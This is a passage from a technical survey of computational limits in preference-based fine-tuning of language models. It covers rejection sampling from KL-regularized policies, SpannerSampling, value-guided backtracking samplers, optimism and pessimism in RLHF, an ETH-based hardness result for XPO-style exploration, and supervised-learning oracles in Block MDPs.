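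An error in Ẑ doesn't bias the result as long as no acceptance probability exceeds 1, because the chance of drawing and then accepting y is still proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). To meet this condition, M·Ẑ must be at least as large as the largest weight, C·Z(x). With N draws, Ẑ is very likely to lie between Z(x)/4 and 2Z(x), and the lower bound makes M ≥ 4C sufficient. M = 1,000 therefore covers values of C up to 250. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampler returns an exact draw from the Gibbs policy.

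Setting M = 4C gives a maximum of about 192C draws per response at δ = 0.01, which is 190 million for the bottom right entry of the table.

Estimating the normalizer takes most of the samples. Step 2 always uses its full 24,000 draws. If Ẑ is accurate, step 3 accepts one draw in M on average, so it usually stops after about 1,000. A developer who wants several responses to the same prompt can reuse Ẑ.

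### Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the cost?

Foster and colleagues prove that coverage limits every algorithm in their framework. Consider problems with rewards between 0 and 1, weight vectors of length at most 1, Y possible responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C*. Suppose an algorithm comes within 1/4 of the best objective value with probability at least 3/4 on all of them. Then either it makes at least Y/8 reward queries, or its number of sampler calls is at least of order

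min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}.

The proof uses a single prompt, to which the reference policy almost always gives the same response, with reward 0. With probability 1/C* or exp(−1/(2β)), whichever is larger, it instead gives a hidden response with reward 1. The hidden response's feature vector is a random direction θ* in d dimensions, and all other responses have zero feature vectors.

A learner could guess responses and request their rewards, but this takes a number of requests proportional to Y, the number of candidates. It could draw from π_ref until the hidden response turns up, which takes about C* draws if C* is the smaller limit. With the strong oracle, it could try different weight vectors, since θ multiplies the odds of the hidden response by exp(θ·θ*/β). But in many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to θ*. The chance that θ·θ* exceeds β is at most exp(−β²d/2),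 and otherwise the odds grow by a factor of at most e. Every failed call returns the same useless response with zero features, so the learner gets no hint about which θ to try next.

Few labels are enough here, because one reward query shows that the hidden response is good once the sampler has produced it. More generally, Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, XPO, whose number of reward queries grows like d²/ε² for a target error of ε, however poor the coverage. XPO achieves this by adding an exploration bonus to the DPO objective, which makes the objective non-convex. Plain online DPO has no bonus and gets feedback on every response it samples, so poor coverage increases the number of both samples and labels it needs.

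Even with enough features, the lower bound stops growing at exp(1/(2β)), the square root of the ceiling in the table. At β = 0.1, it implies only that some problems need on the order of 148 calls, whereas the ceiling is about 22,000.

The sampling oracle also doesn't provide token probabilities, which a real language model does. Only two responses in the proof have nonzero probability under π_ref, so a program that could read token probabilities would find the hidden one almost immediately. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that lower bounds may be harder to prove when the learner has access to these probabilities. But access to them can't make the problem easy in every case. In the satisfiability example, the learner knows from the start that every token has probability 1/2, and the problem is still NP-hard.

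### SpannerSampling

If finding a good response takes about C draws, it is much better to have people label only some of them. SpannerSampling, an algorithm by Foster and colleagues, draws many responses and requests rewards for only a few.

In its spanner phase, the algorithm looks for a small set of response pairs that represents the rest. For each prompt, it draws pairs from π_ref and computes the difference between the two responses' features. If the pairs already labeled give little information about that difference, the algorithm requests both rewards, adds the pair to the set and moves on to the next prompt. For example, if all the labeled pairs differ only in length, the algorithm would add a pair in which only one response cites a source. Each new pair has to add information in a space of d dimensions, so the set's maximum size depends on d and the accuracy required, but not on how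 many unlabeled pairs the algorithm inspects.

The exploration phase repeats these steps:

1. Fit a linear reward to all the labeled pairs by least squares.
2. Take a new prompt and draw a comparison response y′ from π_ref.
3. Use the rejection sampler to draw a second response y, with the predicted reward difference between y and y′ as the reward. If the labeled pairs say too little about this difference, set it to zero.
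4. Request the rewards of both responses and add the pair to the data.

Setting uncertain predictions to zero limits how many samples the rejection sampler needs. A fitted reward can be badly wrong about rare responses, and its Gibbs policy may then have a coverage coefficient near exp(R_max/β) even if C is small for the true reward. On the pairs whose predictions are not set to zero, the predicted difference is within β of the true one. The weights exp(r/β) are therefore off by a factor of at most e, and the algorithm can set M to 8e²·C, or about 59C.

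The truncation would do harm if the optimal policy often produced responses that the labeled pairs don't cover. This becomes less likely as the algorithm inspects more unlabeled pairs, which requires sampling but no labels.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ε no larger than β, the totals are

T_data ≈ R_max²·d²/(βε) and T_comp ≈ C·(R_max²/β²)·T_data².

For R_max = 1, ten features, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 100, that is 10,000 reward queries and a trillion draws from the reference policy. T_data doesn't depend on coverage, and T_comp grows only in proportion to C, as the lower bound suggests it must. The remaining factor of 10^10 comes from the algorithm, not the lower bound, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

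The algorithm also requires a value for C in advance. The policy it returns is the rejection sampler applied to one of the fitted rewards, so it runs a new search for every response a user requests. After 10,000 exploration rounds with C = 100, the settings allow up to about half a million draws per response.

With human comparisons, logistic regression replaces least squares, and the number of labels can grow by the factor exp(R_max) that arises in converting preferences to rewards. Both regressions are convex problems, and the sampling oracle is the weak one, so for linear rewards a developer can implement every subroutine that SpannerSampling calls. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard complexity hypothesis, that no polynomial-time algorithm can match SpannerSampling's guarantees if it explores only with policies from the class.

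### Coverage of responses and of tokens

How large is C for real models? Foster and colleagues point to studies that repeatedly sampled pretrained models and found favorable coverage on tasks of interest. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theoretical reason, proving that next-token maximum-likelihood training can give a model good coverage of its training distribution even when its cross-entropy, the usual measure of fit, is too large to be informative. The result concerns responses like those in the training data, so it is less reassuring if good answers to a prompt are rare in that data.

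Some evidence on long responses also points the other way. If C were as large as the exp(25) ratio that Ye and colleagues cite, the rejection sampler's budget would be over 10^13 draws per response. Yet that ratio, spread evenly over 100 tokens, makes each token only 1.28 times as likely.

Foster and colleagues therefore define a per-token coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the next token after any opening. If the optimal policy doubles the probability of every token in a response, the per-token coefficient is 2 and C is 2^H, or about 10^30 for 100 tokens.

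Foster and colleagues' multi-turn version of SpannerSampling runs in time polynomial in the per-token coefficient, the response length H and the number of features. It learns the policy for the last position first and works back to the beginning, keeping a set of informative openings for each position. This requires restarting generation from a chosen opening, which is easy with a language model. Each step can also be a chunk of text, such as one lemma in a proof, because the running time doesn't depend on how many chunks are possible. They describe the result as a proof of concept, with much worse polynomial factors than SpannerSampling.

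The improvement depends on the stronger realizability assumption that the Gibbs policy belongs to the token-by-token linear class. A linear reward doesn't guarantee this, as the two-token example in the previous section showed.

The assumption can hide the difficulty of a problem, as it does for satisfiability. The reference policy gives each token a probability of 1/2, so the per-token coefficient is at most 2 for every formula. If suitable features were easy to compute, the multi-turn algorithm would solve satisfiability in polynomial time. For a formula with one solution, a feature that records whether an opening agrees with the solution would help greatly, but computing it requires already knowing the solution.

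### Sampling with imperfect value estimates

A developer can avoid assuming that the features are right by training a network to estimate the value V of each opening, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations. If V is exact, choosing each token with probability proportional to π_ref times V produces exact samples from the Gibbs policy. For a per-token coefficient of 2 and 100 tokens, this takes a few hundred draws, ignoring logarithms.

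Trained estimates are never exact, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors can ruin this method. In the paper's example, the reference policy picks each letter uniformly from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the goal is a random string without *c*. The estimates are exact except that they are 10% too high for openings that end in *a*. The sampler then picks *a* about 52.4% of the time. In a string of 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 *a*'s, while a correct sample would have 5,000, give or take 50, so the two distributions barely overlap.

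The errors accumulate because the estimates are inconsistent with each other. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the damage would not grow with length if the estimates were the exact values for some slightly different reward.

Their remedy is to let the sampler delete tokens. The algorithm, VGB, generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989. It moves around the tree of all openings, and from the current one it can add a token or remove the last one:

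- Adding a token has weight π_ref(token)·V̂(longer opening), where V̂ is the estimated value.
- Removing the last token has weight V̂(current opening).

At each step the walk stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a move in proportion to these weights. In the long run, the time it spends at each point in the tree is proportional to the total weight of the connections there, each multiplied by the reference probability of the opening. A finished response has only one connection, to the opening one token shorter, and its weight after this multiplication is π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). The finished responses therefore appear in exactly the Gibbs proportions as long as their own rewards are exact, even if every estimate along the way is wrong.

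Bad estimates can still slow the walk. If they are always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values, VGB needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps per run, ignoring logarithms, and may need on the order of H runs before one ends at a finished response. For H = 100 tokens and a small ε, that is about a million steps in total, or 10,000 with a known modification, while sampling whole responses could take 10^30 draws.

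A trained network is unlikely to meet a uniform error bound. VGB also has a guarantee when errors are small on average, but the average must be over responses from the optimal policy. Low average error on the reference policy's responses isn't enough for any efficient algorithm. Suppose the goal is to find the only satisfying assignment among 2^50. Estimating zero for every partial assignment gives almost no squared error on reference samples, but it doesn't help find the satisfying one.

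This is a serious obstacle, because value networks are usually trained by regression on the reference policy's continuations. An oracle may therefore do well at regression and still return values that don't help the sampler. The average-case guarantee is also weaker, ensuring only that typical responses of the optimal policy don't become too improbable, and it requires more steps, about H⁵.

In an experiment where a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB matched the correct length distribution better than token-by-token sampling did, with an error of 70 compared with 92. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the benefits in their experiments largely required extra computation.

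### How much do the errors cost?

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) compares the estimate for each opening with the average estimate one step later. It proves that if the two can differ by a factor of 1 + ε, some problems with H steps require on the order of (1 + ε)^(2H/3) operations. With ε = 0.1, that is about 575 for 100 steps and 4 × 10^27 for 1,000.

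This is compatible with VGB's polynomial running time, because VGB's guarantee assumes that every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, whereas a 10% discrepancy at each step can compound into a very large error by the end of the response. If the discrepancy per step is at most about 1/H, the total error stays within a constant factor, and Zhu and Lu also obtain polynomial running times. Longer responses therefore require more accurate value networks.

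In *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) prove that even when estimates are always within a constant factor of the true values, any sampling algorithm needs nearly H² queries in the worst case, compared with about H when the values are exact. This answers a question Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010, and it means no algorithm can improve much on the H² version of the random walk without further assumptions.

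One such assumption is that the target distribution belongs to a known class F. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm for this case in which the number of queries grows like H·√(log|F|). For 1,000 tokens and a class of 2^100 distributions, that is about 8,300 queries instead of a million, ignoring factors that depend on the vocabulary and the size of the errors. But the algorithm has to go through all 2^100 distributions, so needing few queries again doesn't mean needing little computation. They suggest looking for a version that needs only an optimization oracle for the class.

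The backtracking walk has another practical drawback, which is that its steps must happen one after another. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps many partial responses, called particles, and extends all of them at once. After each token it copies the promising ones and drops the others, according to the estimated values. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound its error by

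√(H²·A·(D + 1)/N),

where N is the number of particles, A is the per-token coverage coefficient and D measures the average error of the values. For H = 100, A = 2 and D = 1, the bound calls for four million particles to bring the error down to 0.1. They also prove that some dependence on length is unavoidable for methods that never use later values to revise earlier choices.

The experiments used 32 particles. In controlled tests, a 0.6-billion-parameter model imitated its own output under a different prompt. Sampling error was lower when coverage was better and when the values were more accurate, as the theory predicts. On the Math500 benchmark, SMC beat the simpler method of drawing 32 complete answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, both overall and on most individual problems.

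However, the math results didn't fully follow the theory. When Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the value model separated good openings from bad ones, they often solved more problems with settings that matched the target distribution less well. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also lose some of the right ones. That is a bad way to sample from the Gibbs policy, but it does little harm if a developer wants only one correct answer. The exact optimum can therefore require more samples than a good response does.

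## Which optimistic and pessimistic steps hide harder problems?

A learner can easily fit a linear reward by logistic regression and still face a hard computation when it corrects for uncertainty. Both optimism and pessimism involve a search over the confidence set. Theorems usually account for the comparisons used to build this set but not for the computation needed to search it.

### Planning against the worst reward

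Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a pessimistic learner with a fixed dataset. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ and keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of r̂'s. It then returns the policy π that solves

max over π of min over r in the confidence set of E_π[r] − E_μ[r].

Here μ is a known distribution of responses, ideally the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each labeled pair. The learner subtracts E_μ[r] because comparisons determine only reward differences.

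Suppose response A won 600 of 1,000 comparisons against a fixed response, and response B won three of four against the same one. Relative to the fixed response, the best-fitting rewards are 0.41 for A and 1.10 for B. With ζ = 2, A's reward could be as low as 0.28 and B's as low as −1.0. A has the better worst case, even though B has the higher fitted reward.

Finding the worst case in this example requires searching over one number. In general, each policy has its own worst reward, so a solver must search over policies and rewards together. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this step is computationally hard in general. Their guarantee bounds the number of comparisons but not the computation this step requires.

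For linear rewards, the problem is easier than it looks. The log-likelihood is concave, so the weight vectors in the confidence set form a convex set. Suppose the learner also pays the usual KL penalty, which FREEHAND does not include. Swapping the maximum and the minimum then leaves the value unchanged, and the best policy for any fixed reward is its Gibbs policy, with value β·log Z_r. The problem becomes

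min over r in the confidence set of β·log Z_r − E_μ[r], averaged over prompts.

This is a convex function of the reward weights. Its gradient is the average feature vector under the Gibbs policy minus the average under μ, so each step of gradient descent takes one ordinary policy call and some samples. If the features have length at most 1, β = 0.1, and the starting point is within distance 1 of the solution, 50 steps bring the objective within 0.1 of its minimum. Pessimism then takes about 50 times as many policy calls, but each call solves the same kind of problem as before.

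For a neural network, the confidence set is generally not convex in the weights, and the swap can fail. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the limit on the log-likelihood with a penalty for fitting the data badly. With a KL-regularized objective, the penalty version takes a familiar form. Substituting r = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z_r into the expression above leaves −β·E_μ[log π(y|x)] plus a constant, so the learner minimizes

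λ·(DPO loss) − β·E_μ[log π(y|x)],

where λ controls how much the fit to the comparisons matters. The second term is the loss for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses from μ. Liu, Lu and colleagues made this point in the title of a 2024 paper, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF: Your SFT Loss Is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*.

Anyone who can run DPO can run this version, but it assumes that the policy class contains the relevant Gibbs policies, and the user must choose λ. In the convex case, a suitable λ gives the same answer as a given limit ζ. But for a network, some values of ζ may have no matching λ, so the guarantee for the max-min problem does not automatically carry over.

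### Checking each attempt for disagreement

Before deciding whether to consult a person, the preference-to-reward interface of Wang and colleagues compares a new attempt τ with a fixed attempt τ₀ and checks whether

max over r, r′ in the confidence set of [r(τ) − r(τ₀)] − [r′(τ) − r′(τ₀)]

is below a tolerance. The two reward functions enter separately, so the check consists of two searches. One finds the largest reward difference between τ and τ₀ that the data allow, and the other finds the smallest.

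If rewards are linear, a formula replaces both searches. Let z be the difference between the features of τ and τ₀, and let Σ be the sum of zzᵀ over the attempts that people have already compared with τ₀. The disagreement is proportional to

u(z) = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z),

which is large when earlier comparisons said little about the direction z. With 1,000 features, and Σ⁻¹ stored in memory, computing u takes about a million operations.

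A neural network has no such formula. One approach is to add an invented example to the regression, with a very high reward for τ, and increase its weight until the error on the real data reaches the allowed limit. This finds the largest difference if the reward class is convex, but it requires an oracle that can fit labels that no one provided. With a network, the search may stop too early. The interface would then treat the reward functions as agreeing when they don't, and return a wrong reward without asking anyone.

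Wang and colleagues count attempts and human comparisons, but not the work of checking attempts. For a linear class with ten features, reward differences of at most 1 and an algorithm that tolerates reward errors of 0.1, their bound is about 260,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. That figure is the same for a million attempts or a billion, but the number of checks can grow a thousandfold, because the interface checks every attempt it has not seen before, even when it doesn't consult a person.

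*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical algorithm that uses a confidence set and searches for the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain. The implementation avoids this search. It trains several reward functions on resampled data and a value function V_i for each. It then compares every pair of value functions and picks the two attempts in an existing dataset between which V_i − V_j differs most. With five value functions and 1,000 attempts, this takes only 10,000 subtractions, because the program needs just the largest and smallest values of V_i − V_j for each pair of functions.

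The method learned some simulated robot tasks from as few as ten comparisons. But it relies on a few trained networks disagreeing wherever members of the full confidence set do. This can fail because networks trained on similar data can easily make the same mistake.

### Two penalties and a second policy

Xiong and colleagues give two ways to be pessimistic with linear rewards. They use the same measure u, with Σ now summed over all labeled pairs, and a reference feature vector ν. The pointwise version penalizes each response separately and trains the policy on

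r̂(x, y) − c·u(φ(x, y) − ν).

The expected-feature version penalizes the policy as a whole and maximizes the usual KL-regularized objective minus

c·u(E_π[φ(x, y)] − ν).

Suppose the data show which answers are accurate but not whether people prefer a formal or a casual style. Two accurate answers, one formal and one casual, have style features of +1 and −1, and ν is 0 for style. The pointwise penalty is equally large for both answers. The expected-feature penalty disappears for a policy that gives each answer half the time, because the gain on one answer cancels the loss on the other, whichever style people prefer. The expected-feature penalty is never more pessimistic than the pointwise penalty, and it can give a tighter guarantee.

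The pointwise penalty fits into an ordinary policy call because it assigns a number to every response. The penalized reward is no longer linear in the features, so its Gibbs policy generally lies outside the linear softmax class, but a rejection sampler can still compute the penalty for each response it draws. The expected-feature penalty has no value for an individual response, so it can't go into a single policy call. But using it is equivalent to planning against the worst weight vector in an ellipsoid around the fitted one, so the gradient method for the max-min problem applies, with repeated policy calls.

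When Xiong and colleagues' learner can collect new comparisons, it uses two policies. The first is the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward. The second is chosen from the policies that could still be optimal, and it maximizes

u(E_π₁[φ] − E_π₂[φ]),

so that comparing the two policies' responses is as informative as possible.

Minimizing a distance such as u is a convex problem, but maximizing one generally isn't. If responses are strings of n values, each +1 or −1, and the features are those values, u might be largest at any of 2^n responses. For an arbitrary matrix Σ, finding the response that maximizes u is at least as hard as maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

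Xiong and colleagues count rounds and comparisons but not the computation needed to find the second policy. Foster and colleagues classify both this method and the interface of Wang and colleagues as requiring enumeration of an exponentially large set of responses. In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues replace the second policy with variants of the first. These take little computation to produce, but they may not differ in the directions where the data are least informative.

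### One extra line in the DPO loss

XPO's exploration bonus, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, makes optimism look like a small change to a familiar loss. In each round, the algorithm draws a response y from the current policy and a response ỹ from π_ref, and gets a comparison. It then finds the policy that minimizes

(DPO loss on all comparisons) + α·Σ log π(ỹ|x),

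where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far. The added term rewards policies that make those responses less likely.

This counts as optimism because of the same substitution that turned pessimism into supervised fine-tuning. Since r = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z, a lower probability π(ỹ|x) means a higher value β·log Z(x) for any given reward of ỹ. XPO lowers the probability of reference responses, which favors policies whose implied value is much higher than π_ref's. The pessimistic loss has the opposite sign and raises the probability of those responses.

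The bonus greatly reduces the number of comparisons when β is small. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which π_ref rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO's policies all stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for exp(1/(8β))/2 rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. XPO's bound has no exponential in 1/β. It depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution, which need not be π_ref, would cover the policies in the class. With two responses, sampling each half the time covers every policy within a factor of 2.

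But the sign of the bonus also makes the combined loss non-convex. Consider a linear softmax policy with one weight, equal to the implied reward difference between two responses. The DPO loss on a comparison has a second derivative of at most 1/4, while the bonus has a second derivative as low as −α/(4β²). For α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that is −1.25, so the bonus can outweigh the DPO loss. For the same α and β = 1, it is only −0.0125. A program can search over one weight by trying many values, but a grid over d weights grows exponentially with d.

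Xie and colleagues count rounds and assume that the algorithm minimizes the loss exactly in each one. They note that the loss becomes convex when β is large compared with the range of rewards, and expect it to get harder to minimize as β shrinks. In their preliminary experiments with language models, XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly fewer comparisons, so gradient descent evidently found useful policies. Non-convexity alone doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since developers minimize non-convex losses whenever they train a neural network.

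### Why no training loss can fix this

Foster and colleagues later proved that the difficulty does arise, at least in the worst case. They call an algorithm proper if it draws every response it sends for feedback from some policy in its class, though its final policy may take any form. XPO is proper, as is any other method that explores by minimizing a loss over the class and sampling from the resulting policy.

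Their Theorem 4.1 concerns linear softmax policies, numerical feedback and rewards between 0 and 1. Under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no proper algorithm can both

- request a number of rewards polynomial in the number of features d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the allowed error and δ the allowed chance of failure, and
- run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

This holds even if the algorithm has the strong sampling oracle. XPO satisfies the first condition, so under the hypothesis no implementation of it can satisfy the second.

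Under the hypothesis, no randomized algorithm can decide in 2^(o(n)) steps whether a formula with n clauses of three variables each is satisfiable. An algorithm that took 2^(√n) steps would refute it. Foster and colleagues state it as a conjecture, and their theorem assumes it. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, so proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. Refuting it would invalidate the theorem's proof but would not by itself give a fast way to run XPO.

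### Turning a formula into an exploration problem

The proof starts from a problem called Max-k-DNF. There are n true-or-false variables, and each clause specifies the values of up to k of them. The goal is to choose values for all the variables so that as many clauses as possible hold completely. Foster and colleagues convert such a formula into a preference-learning problem with a single prompt:

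1. **Responses.** There is one response per clause, plus an empty response.
2. **Features.** Each variable has a feature. For a clause's response, the feature is 1/k if the clause requires the variable to be true, −1/k if it requires it to be false and 0 if the variable doesn't appear. All features of the empty response are 0.
3. **Reward.** The true weight vector θ* encodes the best assignment, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The response for a satisfied clause then has reward 1, and the empty response has reward 0.
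4. **Reference policy.** It gives the empty response with probability 1 − exp(−1/β). The clauses share the rest equally.

The signs of any policy's weights also encode an assignment. If all its weights are +1 or −1, the policy boosts each satisfied clause by a factor of exp(1/β), which exactly cancels its low reference probability. A clause with even one wrong variable gets a much smaller boost. For k = 10 and a formula in which a tenth of the clauses can hold at once, the proof sets β to about 0.002, which gives the unsatisfied clauses a total probability of at most about 2 × 10^-22. The chance of a non-empty response is therefore roughly the fraction of clauses that the policy's weights satisfy.

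A proper learner faces a circular problem. It keeps seeing the empty response, which carries no information about θ*, until it finds weights that satisfy a substantial fraction of the clauses, and finding such weights was the original problem.

A program that uses a preference learner to solve a formula would have to supply rewards without knowing θ*. Foster and colleagues have the program report a reward of 0 every time, which is correct for the empty response. If the learner never tries a policy that often produces clauses, the zeros are probably all correct, so the learner must succeed and the signs of its final weights satisfy many clauses. If it does try such a policy, some of the zeros may be wrong, but the signs of that policy's weights already give a good assignment. The program therefore checks all the weight vectors the learner used and keeps the best.

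The assignment gets worse in proportion to the number of rewards the learner requests, so the proof works only against learners that need little data. Foster and colleagues therefore need formulas that are hard to approximate even crudely. They show that, under the hypothesis, it is hard to tell whether a fraction 1/n of the clauses can hold at once or only a fraction of at most 1/n^c, for any constant c > 1.

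Such formulas are hard only if k grows like log n, because a random guess satisfies a clause of k variables with probability 2^(−k). In the proof, 1/β then grows like (log n)³, so the theorem allows the learner more than polynomial time in n. Foster and colleagues therefore need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

This construction has only one more response than the number of clauses. The core of the proof even allows a running time polynomial in the number of responses, provided that the final policy also belongs to the class. A program could list every response, so the hard part is choosing weights that make an informative one likely, rather than finding a good response among 2^n as in the earlier satisfiability example.

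### What the theorem leaves possible

The most important exception is choosing which responses to label. A learner that could request the exact reward of any clause could recover everything that matters about θ* from at most n rewards by solving linear equations. SpannerSampling also chooses what to label. Its spanner phase draws from π_ref, which is in the class, but selecting which draws to label makes the method improper. Developers can easily do the same by filtering out uninformative pairs before labelers see them. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on a clever training loss than against active exploration in general.

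A learner can also stay proper and use more data. For linear softmax policies, the DPO loss is convex, and plain online DPO is efficient in each round. Online DPO may need exponentially many labels when β is small, which is consistent with the theorem.

The construction also requires β to shrink as the formula grows, so it doesn't rule out efficient proper methods for a fixed β. It also doesn't show that the problems developers encounter resemble Max-k-DNF, so XPO's good experimental results don't contradict it.

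### Can randomness replace the search?

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces the search for an optimistic reward with random noise. The learner fits the reward weights, adds noise that is larger in directions where it is more uncertain, and plans as if the result were correct. If the noise is normally distributed, about 16% of draws overestimate a given response's reward by at least one standard deviation. This occasional optimism can be enough to drive exploration, and adding the noise takes little computation when rewards are linear.

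The efficient version assumes that both rewards and environment dynamics are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues consider such restrictions unrealistic for language models. For other function classes, a natural counterpart is to draw a reward function from the posterior given the labels, but drawing from the posterior over a large network's weights is itself a hard sampling problem.

Randomization also doesn't avoid Theorem 4.1 if the learner samples its responses from the linear softmax policy for the randomized weights, because the method is still proper. In the Max-k-DNF construction, this sampling would amount to guessing assignments. The learner could instead show the response with the highest randomized reward, which would usually be a clause and therefore informative. That works when there are few enough responses to score them all, but with 10^470 responses, finding the highest-scoring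 one requires another search.

### Doing without optimism and pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* removes the search. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward and another from π_ref, gets a comparison, and refits the reward by maximum likelihood.

This works because sampling from π_ref provides enough exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a Gibbs policy gives any response is within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under π_ref. Any response that the optimal policy is likely to give therefore has a reasonable chance of appearing among the reference responses, and the learner eventually learns how good it is. Without the KL penalty, the best policy might always give a response that π_ref almost never produces, and this argument would fail. The same bound lets a greedy learner do without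 pessimism on a fixed dataset, provided that the data cover the optimal policy.

The assumption that replaces optimism is therefore that β is not too small. The regret bound for general preferences is of order

exp(1/β)·D·log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate preference functions, D measures the complexity of the class and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Take D = 10, N = 2^100 and δ = 0.01, and ignore constants. At β = 1, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 per round after about 23,000 rounds. At β = 0.1, that takes about 200 million.

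Theorem 4.1 suggests that better analysis can't remove the exponential factor. Greedy sampling is proper for linear rewards, and with the strong sampling oracle all its steps run in polynomial time. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* gives a bound with a similar factor for numerical rewards, the kind of feedback that the theorem covers. If the hypothesis holds, no polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ can bound the amount of data greedy sampling needs in that setting for every problem. Greedy sampling is a good replacement for optimism at moderate β, but at small β it saves computation at the expense of needing far more human labels.

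## Is a supervised-learning oracle enough?

Greedy sampling learns only by fitting a reward function, which is supervised learning. If every learner could work this way, the field's working hypothesis that gradient descent finds good fits would settle most questions about computation. For tasks that take several steps, theorists know fairly precisely when supervised learning is enough. Their theorems concern general reinforcement learning, so they don't establish how far these results apply to language models.

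### Many observations, few hidden states

The usual test case is the Block MDP. An MDP (Markov decision process) is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In a Block MDP, the agent sees rich observations, such as camera images, but each observation belongs to one of a few hidden states, and only the hidden state and the action affect what happens next. For example, a robot in a building with ten rooms may never see the same image twice, but each image determines which room the robot is in, and the room determines where each action leads.

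The learner isn't given the mapping from images to rooms. It has a class Φ of candidate decoders, functions from images to rooms, including the true one. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the numbers of rooms, actions and steps and in log|Φ|, however many images there are. But without an oracle, the general algorithms take time polynomial in |Φ| itself.

The natural oracle is one-context regression. It receives independent images, each labeled 0 or 1, where the average label depends only on the room, and it returns a function that predicts this average for new images. The label might indicate whether the robot reached its charger within five moves of taking the picture. This oracle is necessary for reinforcement learning in Block MDPs, because the guessing game described earlier turns any algorithm for that problem into a regression algorithm.

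A supervised-learning oracle is also enough in three special cases that Golowich and colleagues describe. If a dataset already covers all the hidden states, the learner can work backward from the last step with one regression per step. If the task has only one step, random actions explore well enough. If actions have deterministic effects, the learner needs a more ingenious method.

In a combination lock with 50 steps and two actions, a single mistake makes the agent fail, and only a complete success earns a reward. Random actions succeed about once in 10^15 episodes, so a dataset that labels images by their eventual reward contains only zeros as labels. The learner can instead take a random first action and label the next image with that action. Since one action leads to the success state and the other to the failure state, a predictor trained on these labels can tell the two states apart.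 The learner can then repeat this for each later step.

### No useful question to ask

Golowich and colleagues construct an environment in which this trick fails. Each step has a new random bit, and the agent's action is a guess at that bit. The hidden state consists of the current bit and the number of correct guesses so far. The agent earns a reward at the end only if every guess was right. An agent that could read the bit from the image would always earn the reward.

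An agent that follows any fixed sequence of actions guesses right half the time at every step. The hidden states therefore have the same distribution after every sequence, and if each image is labeled with the preceding action, the average label is 1/2 in every hidden state. The average label can differ between states only if the agent's actions already depend on something it has learned from the images.

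The images make this infeasible. Golowich and colleagues generate them with a pseudorandom permutation, which scrambles strings using a secret key so that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the result from random scrambling. Each key corresponds to one decoder, so log|Φ| stays moderate and a short program can still play optimally. But an efficient learner can't compute any label whose average differs noticeably between hidden states, so the best predictor for every dataset it can construct is nearly constant.

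A program that returns the average label can therefore replace the oracle. If an efficient learner succeeded with the oracle, it would also succeed with this program and so break the permutation. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom permutations with sub-exponential security exist. With H steps, A actions and S hidden states, the learner must then, for some constant c > 0, either run for at least 2^((H·A·S·log|Φ|)^c) steps or have an oracle whose error is at most the reciprocal of that number.

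This theorem rules out a reduction, but it doesn't show that exploration takes longer than regression, because regression is also intractable for these images. Golowich and colleagues prove separately that exploration takes longer, using a variant of the assumption that learning parities with noise is hard. In a simplified version of their construction, each image contains a noisy parity report mixed with a hidden bit. A regression label can reveal the bit, and subtracting it leaves a report that is correct with probability 1/2 + δ. An exploring agent gets no such label, so it can cancel the bit only by combining two images from the same episode, which leaves a report that is correct with probability 1/2 + 2δ².

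For δ = 0.01, those probabilities are 51% and 50.02%. Distinguishing them from coin flips takes on the order of 10,000 and 25 million reports, respectively, and the assumption implies that the difference in running time can be much larger. For any constant C, Golowich and colleagues construct a family of Block MDPs in which regression may itself be slow, but finding policies that reach every hidden state takes at least (H·A·S·log|Φ|)^C times as long, under a mild condition on how much data the algorithms use.

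### Predicting from pairs

Two-context regression is the same task with two images per label. The average label may depend on the hidden states of both images. For example, the oracle might receive pairs of images and predict whether the robot took the second image immediately after the first.

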